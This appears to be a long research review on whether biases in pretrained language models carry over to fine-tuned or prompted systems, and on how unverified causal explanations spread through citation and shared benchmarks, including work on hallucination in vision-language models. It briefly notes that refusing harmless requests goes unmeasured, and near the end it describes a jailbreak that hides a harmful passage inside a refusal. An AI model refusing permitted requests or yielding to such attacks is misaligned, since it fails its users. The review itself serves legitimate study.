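Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, examined whether bias in embeddings carries over to the applications that use them. They knew of no earlier research that had confirmed that it does, although a survey by Blodgett and colleagues had found that a third of papers on bias in language technology concerned embeddings.

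The usual measure of bias in an embedding is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For each word *w*, it compares the average similarity to two sets of words, such as male words *A* and female words *B*:

s(w) = mean similarity of w to A − mean similarity of w to B

If "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.30 to the male words and 0.20 to the female words, its score is 0.10. WEAT then compares the scores of two groups of words, such as career words and family words.

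Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made embeddings more or less biased, either by changing the training text or by adjusting the vectors after training. They then built applications on each version. One was a coreference system, which works out whom a pronoun refers to, and the others detected hate speech in English and Spanish. For each application they measured the gap in precision or recall between groups, such as tweets aimed at women and tweets aimed at men. If bias in the embedding determined bias in the application, this gap should have risen and fallen with the embedding's bias.

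They did so in only a few settings. In the coreference task, the correlation was moderate and positive for word2vec embeddings but not significant for fastText embeddings. For recall in English hate speech detection, it was positive when the researchers altered the finished vectors and negative when they changed the training text. The researchers found no positive correlation for gender bias in Spanish.

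A weak correlation could also mean that the two measures test different things. WEAT's lists of career and family words resemble the occupations in a coreference test much more than they do abusive tweets. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the analysis with word lists taken from the application tests, and reports a moderate to high correlation for coreference but still little or none for hate speech. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero produced a coreference system with a gap of about 0.1 in F1.

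*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examines a strong correlation that earlier researchers found by measuring both kinds of bias on the same dataset. The correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the internal measure was computed on a different dataset. A high correlation may therefore reflect the test sentences that two measures share, as well as a bias that the model carries from one setting to another.

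### The bias transfer hypothesis

Most developers later moved from fixed embeddings to pretrained models such as BERT and RoBERTa, in which a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. To build a classifier, a developer adds a new output layer and fine-tunes the whole model on labelled examples. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) calls the old explanation, as applied to these models, the bias transfer hypothesis. It holds that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over into the systems that developers fine-tune from it, where they can cause harm.

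The tests used two classifiers built from RoBERTa. One predicted a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed, and the other flagged toxic comments. The occupation classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". The toxicity classifier was more likely to wrongly flag comments that mentioned certain groups.

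Steed and colleagues then changed the pretrained model before fine-tuning it. They applied SentenceDebias, a version of the projection method for sentence representations, at up to 50 times its normal strength. This reduced the stereotypes they measured in the pretrained model, but the gaps between pronouns in the fine-tuned occupation classifier hardly changed. Across occupations, the gaps with and without SentenceDebias correlated at 0.96.

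Gonen and Goldberg's results suggest that SentenceDebias may have only hidden the bias. Steed and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by replacing the pretrained weights with random ones, which contain no stereotypes to hide, and fine-tuning the model on the biographies alone. The occupation classifier still had nearly the same pattern of gaps, so it could have learned that pattern entirely from the biographies. The toxicity classifier's biases shrank somewhat on average, but the largest, such as the one against the word "gay", did not.

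In a regression, the fine-tuning data appeared to be the main source of the bias. A 10 per cent rise in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5 per cent rise in the classifier's relative accuracy for women in that occupation. Large changes in the pretrained model's bias were associated with changes of about half a per cent, in the opposite direction to the one expected. But when the researchers balanced the pronouns in the fine-tuning data, the gaps again hardly changed, so the fine-tuning explanation, at least in its simplest form, failed the same kind of test as the pretrained-model explanation. The share of "she" biographies must be a proxy for something else, perhaps the way people write about men and women in the same job.

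The toxicity task shows why neither change worked. When Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model kept its pattern of bias (correlation 0.93), while the model with random weights lost it (0.09). But when even a few mentions remained, the random model learned the same biases. For this task, either pretraining or fine-tuning could supply the bias alone, so removing one source accomplished little while the other remained. The failure of an upstream remedy is therefore good evidence that cleaning the pretrained model is not enough, but much weaker evidence that the pretrained model's bias does not matter.

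### Mitigation that carried over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion with the same model. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one labelled dataset while discouraging bias, then discarded the output layer and fine-tuned the model on a second dataset without any such measure. For hate speech, the training objective was

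prediction error + α Σ φ(w)²

where φ(w) is how much the prediction changes when the group term *w* disappears from the sentence, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The model thus learned to rely less on words such as "Muslim".

The study's sham control gave the model the same extra training without the debiasing. The false-alarm gap in the table measures how much the rate at which harmless sentences are wrongly flagged as hate speech varies with the group they name. The news sentences all mention such groups and are harmless. The last two tasks used a different debiasing method, which trains the model to hide dialect or gender from a second classifier.

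| Final task and measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Extra training only | Extra training with debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| posts on Gab, false-alarm gap | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| posts on Stormfront, false-alarm gap | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Gab classifier, accuracy on news | 72.1 | 66.7 | 75.3 |
| Stormfront classifier, accuracy on news | 73.1 | 77.0 | 81.2 |
| harmless tweets in African American English, accuracy | 78.8 | 79.0 | 81.2 |
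| pronoun resolution, gap in F1 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

Debiasing did better than the sham in every row, so some of its effect survived the second round of training. But the sham accounts for 70 to 77 per cent of the improvement in the false-alarm gap. On pronoun resolution, the extra training made the bias worse, and debiasing only partly reversed this. The scores on news sentences also varied widely between runs. Treating the final classifier directly still reduced the false-alarm gap the most, to about 4 on both sets of posts.

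These results conflict less with those of Steed and colleagues than they appear to, because "upstream" meant different things in the two studies. Steed and colleagues altered the general associations in a pretrained model, whereas Jin and colleagues trained the model on a labelled task, often close to the final one, and penalised the behaviour they later measured. Steed and colleagues regard the earlier results as compatible with their own, because both suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned in pretraining.

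Another experiment by Jin and colleagues fits poorly with the idea that later training pollutes a clean representation. If that idea were right, freezing the debiased weights and training only the new output layer should have preserved the benefit best. Freezing reduced the false-alarm gap further on Gab, but on Stormfront it widened the gap and cut accuracy on news sentences from 81.2 to 64.6 per cent, and on African American English it cut accuracy from 81.2 to 64.8 per cent. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model has too little flexibility and relies on simple cues instead.

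### Lower stereotype scores and damaged models

Many debiasing papers report only a stereotype score, without testing the model in an application. StereoSet, a common benchmark, gives a model an incomplete sentence such as "our housekeeper is" and compares the probabilities of a stereotypical ending, an ending that contradicts the stereotype, and an unrelated one such as "computer". The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model rates the stereotypical ending as more probable than the contradicting one. The ideal score is 50, which a model choosing at random would also get.

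Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, therefore checked what five methods did to the models' command of language. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts real text well. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. They also computed StereoSet's language-modelling score, the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a meaningful ending to an unrelated one. These are their results for gender bias in the small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019:

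| Method | Stereotype score | Perplexity | Language-modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62.7 | 30.2 | 91.0 |
| further training on text with genders swapped | 64.0 | 35.3 | 90.4 |
| further training with more dropout | 63.4 | 37.4 | 90.4 |
| INLP | 60.2 | 42.5 | 91.6 |
| Self-Debias | 60.8 | 31.9 | 89.1 |
| SentenceDebias | 56.1 | 65.5 | 87.4 |

INLP trains a classifier to detect gender in the representation, removes the information the classifier used, and repeats the process. Self-Debias prompts the model to produce discriminatory text and then lowers the probability of the words this prompt made more likely, much as contrastive decoding subtracts the scores of an impaired run.

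SentenceDebias achieved the best stereotype score but more than doubled the perplexity, so some of its gain may be a side effect of damage to the model. Random damage alone does not fit the figures, however. To lower the stereotype score from 62.7 to 56.1, it would have had to make about half of the model's choices random. If the same share of choices between meaningful and unrelated endings had become random, the language-modelling score would have dropped to about 70, but it was still 87.4. This comparison is not conclusive, because a damaged model might still reject an unrelated ending such as "our housekeeper is computer" while losing finer preferences.

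On BERT, by contrast, the same method lowered the stereotype score by less than a point and left perplexity almost unchanged. Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned the debiased models on ordinary language tasks and found little loss of performance. They suggest that fine-tuning helps a model relearn what debiasing removed. If so, fine-tuning could presumably also restore some stereotypes, which would fit the results of Steed and colleagues.

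### Uneven debiasing in newer models

In *BIASEDIT*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply the old premise to newer models. They write that unless someone changes its parameters, a model "remains inherently biased" and cannot serve as an unbiased starting point for other systems. Their method, BiasEdit, trains small networks to adjust some of a model's weights until stereotypical sentences and their opposites are equally probable. They compared it with several older methods. The table shows the stereotype scores for gender, with the change in the language-modelling score in brackets.

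| Method | GPT-2 medium | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65.6 | 69.3 | 70.2 | 72.3 |
| SentenceDebias | 68.0 (+0.3) | 68.9 (−2.7) | 68.4 (−0.6) | 68.6 (−0.2) |
| INLP | 63.2 (−5.2) | 52.2 (−12.5) | 69.2 (+0.4) | 68.2 (−1.4) |
| Self-Debias | 60.3 (−3.5) | 65.7 (−35.9) | 61.8 (−39.3) | 65.5 (−40.0) |
| BiasEdit | 49.4 (−8.8) | 48.6 (−4.8) | 46.2 (−8.8) | 49.2 (−13.4) |

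Few of the older gains hold across model families. INLP nearly removed the preference for stereotypes in Gemma but changed almost nothing in Mistral. SentenceDebias had given the small GPT-2 its best score but made the medium version slightly worse. Meade and colleagues had judged Self-Debias the most reliable method and found that it did little harm to language modelling, but on the three newer models it lowered the language-modelling score to between 54 and 59, not far above chance. Those models still preferred the stereotype in more than 60 per cent of cases, so damaging a model's language modelling does not automatically give it a good stereotype score.

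BiasEdit's stereotype scores came close to 50 on every model. Xu and colleagues trained it to equalise the two kinds of sentence in one part of StereoSet and measured these scores on another part, so the edits evidently generalise to new sentences of the same type. But a stereotype score doesn't show whether the edits make a recruitment tool or a content filter any fairer, which is the question Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues raised about embeddings.

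### Bias in prompted models

Many developers now write an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples, instead of fine-tuning the model's weights. Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, tested the bias transfer hypothesis in this setting on versions of Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral tuned to follow instructions.

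The test used WinoBias, a set of sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. The researchers measured which occupation the model linked to the pronoun, first from its ordinary next-token probabilities and then from its answers to a multiple-choice question. If a model chose "mechanic" in 80 per cent of the sentences with "he" and 50 per cent of those with "she", its bias for that occupation was 30 percentage points. Across occupations, the two measures of bias correlated at 0.94 or more in all four models.

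Instructions changed the bias very little. With three worked examples in the prompt, the smaller Llama model's average bias was 25.7 points. The most effective request for gender equality, combined with worked examples that contradicted stereotypes, lowered it to 23.2. A request for misogyny, with stereotypical examples, raised it to 31.1. The correlation between the model's biases under these prompts and its original biases stayed at 0.97 or above.

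In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) extended the work to other social groups. The correlations were at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socioeconomic status, but fell as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation. They also compared two models before and after instruction tuning. Average gender bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon. The pattern across occupations hardly changed, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98.

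A correlation measures whether the same occupations have the largest biases, not how large those biases are. If prompting halved every bias, the correlation would be exactly 1. The larger Llama model's average bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points when it answered questions without worked examples, but the correlation was still 0.94. A model can therefore show "strong transfer" even though it has lost more than half of its measured bias.

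The high correlations are also less surprising than they would be in a fine-tuned system, because both measurements come from the same weights and the same sentences. The experiment therefore largely tests whether a model behaves consistently when the question format changes. Sivakumar and colleagues used a single measure for both settings because mismatched measures may have hidden transfer in earlier studies. This is reasonable, but *Choose Your Lenses* gives reason to repeat the test with different sentences in each setting.

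### Prompts against stereotypes

Sivakumar and colleagues tested several published prompts for reducing bias and two of their own. The more successful of the published ones, which they call causality-based debiasing, replaces sensitive terms with neutral placeholders and then restores them. Their own prompts stated the opposite of common stereotypes, such as that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The table shows the correlation with each model's original biases and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

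| Model | No debiasing | Causality-based | Opposite stereotypes ("all") | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.94 | 0.88 | −0.80 | 46.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98 | 0.69 | −0.62 | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.56 | 23.1% |
| Falcon 40B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 14.0% |

They suggest that better reasoning helps a model respond to debiasing. The results for the opposite-stereotype prompt fit this suggestion, though four models is a small sample. The results for the causality-based method do not fit it well, because the strongest model responded much less than the smaller Llama did.

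For the smaller Llama, they also ran a sham control that put irrelevant sentences such as "all people are alive" in front of the question. The average bias was 28.9 points with these sentences, 18.1 with the opposite-stereotype prompt about "all" flutists, and 9.3 with a version about "most" flutists, so the content of the prompts clearly mattered. But the "all" version mostly reversed the bias. The model was right in 95.4 per cent of the sentences that contradicted a stereotype and only 80.5 per cent of those that matched one. With "most", the figures were 96.6 and 95.4, which looks more like a selective correction.

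Causality-based debiasing reduced the average bias to 5.7 points, but accuracy was 90.3 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent with the irrelevant sentences. One possible reason is that the model became more willing to choose "Unknown", which the multiple-choice format offers as an answer. A model that always chose it would have zero bias but would be wrong about every sentence with a clear answer. Reporting how often the model answered "Unknown" would show how much of the reduction in bias came from this change.

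### Several claims under one name

The bias transfer hypothesis can fail for a fine-tuned classifier and hold for a prompted model because their biases come from different sources. A classifier is fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples, and the associations in them can replace or duplicate those learned in pretraining. A prompted model's bias can come only from its existing weights and the prompt. Instruction tuning also changes the weights, but models probably learn little from it about whether "she" refers to the mechanic, which would explain why the pattern of bias persisted afterwards in Mistral and Falcon.

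This account is plausible, but the studies also used different measures of bias and different types of model. RoBERTa is much smaller than the prompted models and learned to fill in missing words, while the prompted models learned to predict the next word. Sivakumar and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Yang Trista Cao and colleagues that found little transfer in fine-tuned models of both types. That suggests the method of adaptation matters more than the type of model, although Cao and colleagues attributed their result to mismatched measures and noisy data. A cleaner comparison would fine-tune one copy of a model, prompt another copy for the same task, and score both in the same way.

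The name also covers claims of different strength. One is that biases in a pretrained model predict those of the system built from it. This held to some degree even in the fine-tuned classifiers of Steed and colleagues, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.59, and much more strongly in the prompted models. It does not hold for every measure, though. As the title of *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) indicates, an association inside a model can be a poor guide to its decisions. The paper's review describes bias as a family of context-dependent measurements.

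Debiasing methods depend on the stronger claim that removing the pretrained bias would remove the later one. Steed and colleagues tested that claim on two fine-tuned classifiers, and it failed. For prompted models, Sivakumar and colleagues say that they show correlation and not causation, yet they conclude that fairer pretrained models are "the most direct solution". Their only evidence from changing a model's internals is an exploratory experiment in which steering a few attention heads partly reduced bias. One could test their conclusion by editing a model with a method such as BiasEdit and prompting it with the WinoBias questions. Testing a second copy of the original model, with random changes of the same size to the same weights, would show whether any improvement came from removing stereotypes or from changing the weights at all.

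## How an untested explanation spreads

For several years, researchers removed bias from word embeddings because they assumed the bias would otherwise reach the applications built on them. When Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested that assumption, they knew of no earlier study that had confirmed it. A hypothesis can become a premise without anyone declaring it true, if later researchers cite it, build on it and test their methods where it seems to work.

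### Citation

A well-documented case comes from medicine. Many papers on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, state that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) searched the PubMed database for every English-language paper that discussed this claim, found 242, and traced the 675 citations between them.

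Ten of the papers contained experiments that were directly relevant to the claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and they received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these ten papers. The other six weakened or contradicted it and received 6 per cent. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which together had examined 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Two more of the six came from the same laboratory as the four supporting papers, so the six seem to have been neglected because of their results, not because of who reported them.

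Greenberg called this citation bias. He also found "amplification", in which papers support a claim by citing others that contain no data on it. One review article was part of 63 per cent of the citation chains in the network. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, while the number of supportive chains grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The growth in chains is less alarming than it looks, because a review that cites four papers and is cited by fifty others creates 200 chains.

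Other papers changed the meaning of what they cited. One study had found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirmation. Another paper stated as fact that β amyloid appears before other damage, but the study it cited had said only that the deposits "may represent early changes". Greenberg found the same distortions in research proposals to the US National Institutes of Health.

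Greenberg sorted most of the statements himself, and a colleague checked 17 per cent of the papers. Biased citation also does not prove a claim false. Others have since used his method. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports the same pattern in 51 studies of an operation to remove tumours from the lungs, where a paper that questioned the operation received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces claims about food and water through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents.

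This analogy is not evidence about machine learning, where papers, reviewers and experiments work differently, but it suggests what to look for. For example, *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* names language priors as one of two main factors behind hallucination and cites Leng and colleagues, among others. Leng and colleagues relied on earlier studies for the claim that priors cause errors on clear photographs, so a reader who wants the evidence has to go back at least two steps.

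### The evidence in motivation sections

A motivation section presents a hypothesis as the reason for a method. Chan and colleagues complained that papers on attention treated a method's success as confirming its premise, and Kim and colleagues found that few papers on missing knowledge had tested whether the knowledge was missing.

Two papers from the earlier discussion of attention, *Conscious Gaze* and the one on closed-form steering, can serve as examples, together with four others:

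- Xie, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting*, strengthen attention to the parts of an image that matter for the question.
- Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MHSA*, train a small network to correct a model's attention.
- Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, alter the output of the vision encoder and add a form of contrastive decoding.
- Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, weaken the influence of text inside selected attention heads.

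The table shows how each paper supports its causal premise before presenting results for its method. It illustrates the kinds of support but does not measure how common each kind is in the field.

| Paper | Cause it names | Kind of support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* | fading attention to the image | citation, correlation | more hallucinated words where attention is low |
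| *Conscious Gaze* | attention drifting from image to text | example, correlation | a picnic scene and 2,000 captions |
| Xie and colleagues | too little attention to relevant parts of the image | example, correlation | attention in correct and hallucinated answers |
| Ding and colleagues | faulty patterns of attention | citation | an earlier hallucination detector |
| Huang and colleagues | three faults in the vision encoder | correlation, intervention with a control | noise fed in before or after the encoder |
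| Cheng and colleagues | text outweighing the image | citation, intervention | switching off the image or text part of an attention head |

The correlations are real findings, but the wording used to describe them tends to get stronger. *Conscious Gaze* calls the drift of attention "a dominant cause of hallucination" on the basis of an example in which a model invents a dog at a picnic and data on when hallucinations occur in captions by a single model, InstructBLIP. Xie and colleagues accurately describe their result as a strong correlation, but conclude in the next sentence that it is essential to make the model attend more to the right evidence, which follows only if the low attention causes the errors.

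Ding and colleagues start from DHCP, an earlier program that detects hallucinations from a model's attention to the image. They ask whether correcting the attention patterns that reveal hallucinations could also prevent them. The question is reasonable, but their formal statement of the problem already refers to "the attention patterns causing hallucinations". A pattern that helps detect hallucinations may not cause them, and correcting it may not prevent them, just as lowering a fever does not cure an infection. Their corrector also learns partly from the right answers, so any gain should be compared with that of a corrector trained on the right answers alone.

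Huang and colleagues did more to test their premise. They suspected that the vision encoder produces traces of common objects regardless of its input, so they asked the model ten questions about each of several objects. When they fed random noise through the encoder, the model answered yes to all ten questions about a person and eight of the ten about skis. When they replaced the encoder's output with noise, the model answered yes to none of the questions about a person and one about skis. The language model received meaningless input both times, so the difference suggests that the encoder caused the false answers.

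The experiment is still inconclusive. Noise that has passed through the encoder may resemble the language model's usual image input more closely than noise added afterwards, and this alone could make "Yes" more likely. Errors on random noise may also have little to do with errors on clear photographs, a limitation shared by Leng and colleagues' work with noisy pictures.

Cheng and colleagues reject attention weights as a measure of influence because they are "inherently correlational". The output of an attention head is a sum, so they split it exactly into a part that comes from image tokens and a part that comes from text tokens. The effect of the text part on a yes/no answer is then

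effect of text = margin with both parts − margin without the text part

and likewise for the image part. Suppose the margin in favour of "Yes" is 0.4. It rises to 0.7 without the head's image part and falls to −0.1 without its text part. The image part then has an effect of −0.3 and the text part an effect of +0.5, so within this head the text favours "Yes" against the image. The method weakens the text part in heads where the two conflict and the text has much the larger effect. To save time it estimates the effects from a gradient, and Cheng and colleagues compared these estimates with the results of actually switching the parts off.

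This is direct evidence about what influences an answer. It is harder to tell whether the text part carries a language prior, because the text tokens include the question, and those after the image already contain information from it, picked up in earlier layers. A conflict between the text and image parts also doesn't show which is right, since the image part may be the one that is wrong about the picture.

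Papers on other failures can test their premise too, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction.

### Shared test beds

An explanation can also survive because researchers keep testing methods on the same models. SHIELD's main experiments used LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, three models from 2023. Huang and colleagues say these choices "follow standard practice in recent multimodal hallucination studies" and ensure a fair comparison. They are right that a new method is hard to judge unless it is tested on the same models as competing methods. *Conscious Gaze* used versions of the same three models and one more.

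Benchmarks also reuse images. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists 30 hallucination benchmarks, and at least 16 of them take some or all of their images from COCO.

This repetition makes the evidence for an explanation look larger than it is. Take the earlier example, in which a gain was 1.5 times as likely if the proposed cause was right, and one gain raised its probability from 50 to 60 per cent. Ten independent gains would multiply the odds by

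1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

and raise the probability to 98 per cent. Ten gains on one model and one set of questions are worth far less, because a quirk of that model could produce all of them. LLaVA-1.5's reluctance to answer "Yes" on COCO's random questions is such a quirk, since a moderate push towards "Yes" can raise its score there whatever the reason for the push.

Baselines pass from paper to paper in the same way. Huang and colleagues followed the original setup of visual contrastive decoding, so their baseline was the unmodified model with sampled answers. Against that baseline, SHIELD raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 on COCO's adversarial questions from 78.9 to 82.5 per cent. But Yin and colleagues, and Si and colleagues, both report 83.6 per cent for the unmodified model with greedy decoding. Comparisons across papers are rough, but SHIELD may offer no gain over greedy decoding on the adversarial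 questions, although its 91.3 per cent on the random questions is well above the 87.1 for greedy decoding. Huang and colleagues take SHIELD's performance on the adversarial questions as a sign that encoder faults are "major contributors to hallucinations".

Methods based on opposite explanations can both improve results on the same benchmark. Ren and colleagues attributed failures to the language decoder, ruled out the encoder and reported higher accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE. Huang and colleagues attributed failures to the encoder and also reported higher accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE. Both explanations could be partly right, but neither gain is evidence against the other explanation, because each method only had to beat a baseline.

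Xie and colleagues evaluated their method on five recently released models. Huang and colleagues added three newer Qwen models in an appendix, where accuracy on the adversarial questions rose by 0.8 to 1.2 points, compared with 3.6 for LLaVA-1.5 and 6.4 for InstructBLIP. However, the three analyses that introduce SHIELD's explanation all used LLaVA-1.5, and running the method on a new model does not repeat them. An explanation developed on LLaVA-1.5 can therefore spread to other model families without anyone checking whether they have the same fault.

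### Surveys of causes

A survey has to organise hundreds of papers, and it is natural to sort them by the cause they address. A method paper may offer the cause of a failure as a conjecture, but a survey organised this way uses that cause as a heading and presents the method as an example of how to treat it. A reader then cannot easily tell that the method might work for another reason.

Bai and colleagues discuss "the root causes of hallucinations" under data, model, training and inference, and say they link mitigation strategies closely to those causes. They place language priors under model and weak attention to the image under inference. To illustrate language priors, they describe a model that calls a red banana yellow. The example resembles the black banana of Leng and colleagues but leaves out the noise, so it describes the error happening on a clear image, which the original experiment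 did not prove.

The survey is often careful. It attributes the attention explanation to "some works" and treats the effect of overly detailed training descriptions as an open question. A long list of causes can also supply rival explanations. For example, Bai and colleagues mention that models may answer "Yes" too often because their training contains few questions about absent things. That would produce false "Yes" answers on POPE even if the models had no prior about forks or bananas.

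Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, cover text models. They started with 157 articles and kept 30, dropping 58 because they could not obtain the full text. One table lists ten root causes, each with a trigger, a typical result and one representative paper, and they discuss further papers in the text. They sensibly conclude that hallucinations rarely have a single cause, but listing ten causes does not test any of them.

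Some of the citations also fail to support the claims attached to them:

- Lamba and colleagues cite Wang and Sennrich for the claim that under-specified questions raise the risk of hallucination. That study was about translating medical and other texts, and it tested no questions.
- For the claim that a model's architecture can favour fluent falsehoods, the table cites a paper on turning text into speech.
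- For the claim that LLaMA invented legal sources after fine-tuning on legal texts, the reference leads to a paper on correcting a model's mistakes by adding neurons. It appeared in January 2023, a month before the first LLaMA model.

The last of these is probably a mix-up of references. Because of such mistakes, someone who cites the survey as support for the proposed causes will pass on evidence that does not exist, although the causes may still be correct.

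### Why the premise escapes attention

Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology in *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020). They found that the papers' motives were often vague or inconsistent, and that the techniques for measuring or reducing bias matched those motives poorly. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues warned of a biased search engine but tested their remedy only on word embeddings. Blodgett and colleagues were mainly concerned with why bias is harmful and to whom, not with what causes it. Still, their review is evidence from within the field that a paper can pass peer review even when its opening argument and its experiments concern different things.

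Authors also have an incentive not to question a shared premise. A paper proposing a new method has to identify a shortcoming in earlier ones, and it is easier to find one in how they intervene than in their explanation of the failure. The paper on closed-form steering says its predecessors lack an explicit target for attention to the image, a rule for when to intervene and a rule for how strongly. None of these limitations concerns whether low attention causes hallucination. *Conscious Gaze* objects that earlier methods act too late or too broadly, and Ding and colleagues object that they use fixed rules. If the underlying explanation is wrong, all of these improvements address the wrong cause.

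There are exceptions. Ding and colleagues point out that contrastive decoding assumes hallucinated and correct words respond differently to a distorted input, and that this may not always hold. Bendre and colleagues test this assumption.

Researchers' attachment to their own ideas probably also helps untested explanations spread. The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin described the problem in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, published in *Science* in 1890. He argued that a researcher who has offered an explanation grows fond of it and begins to notice the facts that fit and overlook the rest. The explanation becomes a "ruling theory". A working hypothesis is safer because its purpose is to suggest tests, but a researcher with only one can easily come to defend it in the same way. Chamberlin advised developing several hypotheses at the same time and considering each one fairly.

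Chamberlin also thought that considering several hypotheses at once would help with events that have several causes. Rivers, glaciers and movements of the earth's crust may all have shaped the basins of the Great Lakes, and someone who finds signs of one may stop looking for the others. The useful question is how much each contributed. Vankadaru and DuTell took this approach to object hallucination, varying the strength of the prior and the clarity of the image in the same experiment. Such studies take more work than a single comparison with a baseline, and they seldom produce a simple explanation.

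### When a rough explanation is good enough

An engineer could reply that this matters little if the method works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation. Batch normalisation made networks train faster, although its inventors were probably wrong about why. Even Lipton and Steinhardt did not object to speculation that was labelled as such. A rough idea can lead researchers to a useful method they would not otherwise have tried, and waiting for a complete explanation would delay such discoveries.

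A developer who wants better captions from LLaVA-1.5 can judge SHIELD by its measured effects without deciding whether the encoder was at fault. SHIELD lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 48.8 to 36.6 per cent. Its plausibility constraint alone gave 50.2 per cent, so it does not explain the improvement. On AMBER, the captions also covered more of the objects that were present, so the model had probably not just become less informative. Each caption took 7.3 seconds instead of 2.6. Scores for reading text in images rose from 92 to 135, while those for arithmetic fell from 72.5 to 57.5 and those for translation from 95.5 to 82.5.

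This defence depends on the method improving performance on the task in question by more than a simpler change would. Visual contrastive decoding did not meet that condition in tests by Bendre and colleagues, where greedy decoding did better on captions and took less compute. The defence is also weak if the measurements omit the harm a method does, for example if researchers count the extra dangerous requests a model refuses but not the harmless ones it now refuses.

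The explanation matters more when a developer wants to use the method under conditions where it has not been tested. Past results can show that SHIELD helped LLaVA-1.5 with photographs from COCO, but whether it will help a new model with medical scans depends on why it helped. A wrong explanation can also lead researchers to study the wrong component later, even if the first method built on it was useful.

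Relying on a rough explanation is particularly risky in jailbreak defence, because attackers search for the inputs it does not cover. For instance, training Llama-2 to recover from a harmful start gave it less protection when Lyu and colleagues put the harmful passage inside a refusal. A developer who believed the weakness lay in the first few tokens would have had little reason to try that attack.

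## What uneven gains across models can and cannot show

Someone who doubts the explanation behind a method can try the method on other models. Suppose it helps one model, makes no difference to another and harms a third. A method that does the same thing to every model, and corrects no error selectively, can produce all three results, so they don't show that only the model that improved had the supposed fault.

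### One push, three results

In a worked example, three hypothetical models answer yes/no questions about objects, half of which are present. Each model's margin in favour of "Yes" follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for present objects and −1 for absent ones. The distance between the centres is d′, the measure from signal-detection theory used for the yes-bias. It is 2 for all three models, so they tell present from absent objects equally well.

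The models differ only in their threshold *c*, the margin above which they answer "Yes". The best threshold is 0, halfway between the two curves, and a positive *c* means that the model leans towards "No". If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then

accuracy = ½ Φ(1 − c) + ½ Φ(1 + c)

The first term counts the present objects that the model affirms and the second the absent objects that it denies. With *c* = 0.5, accuracy is ½ × 0.691 + ½ × 0.933 = 0.812. Now a method pushes every margin 0.5 towards "Yes", which has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.5. This model's threshold moves to 0, and its accuracy rises to Φ(1) = 0.841. Here are the results for all three models, with the last three columns in per cent:

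| Threshold | Accuracy | Absent objects affirmed | Present objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0 | 81.2 → 84.1 | 6.7 → 15.9 | 30.9 → 15.9 |
| 0.25 → −0.25 | 83.4 → 83.4 | 10.6 → 22.7 | 22.7 → 10.6 |
| 0 → −0.5 | 84.1 → 81.2 | 15.9 → 30.9 | 15.9 → 6.7 |

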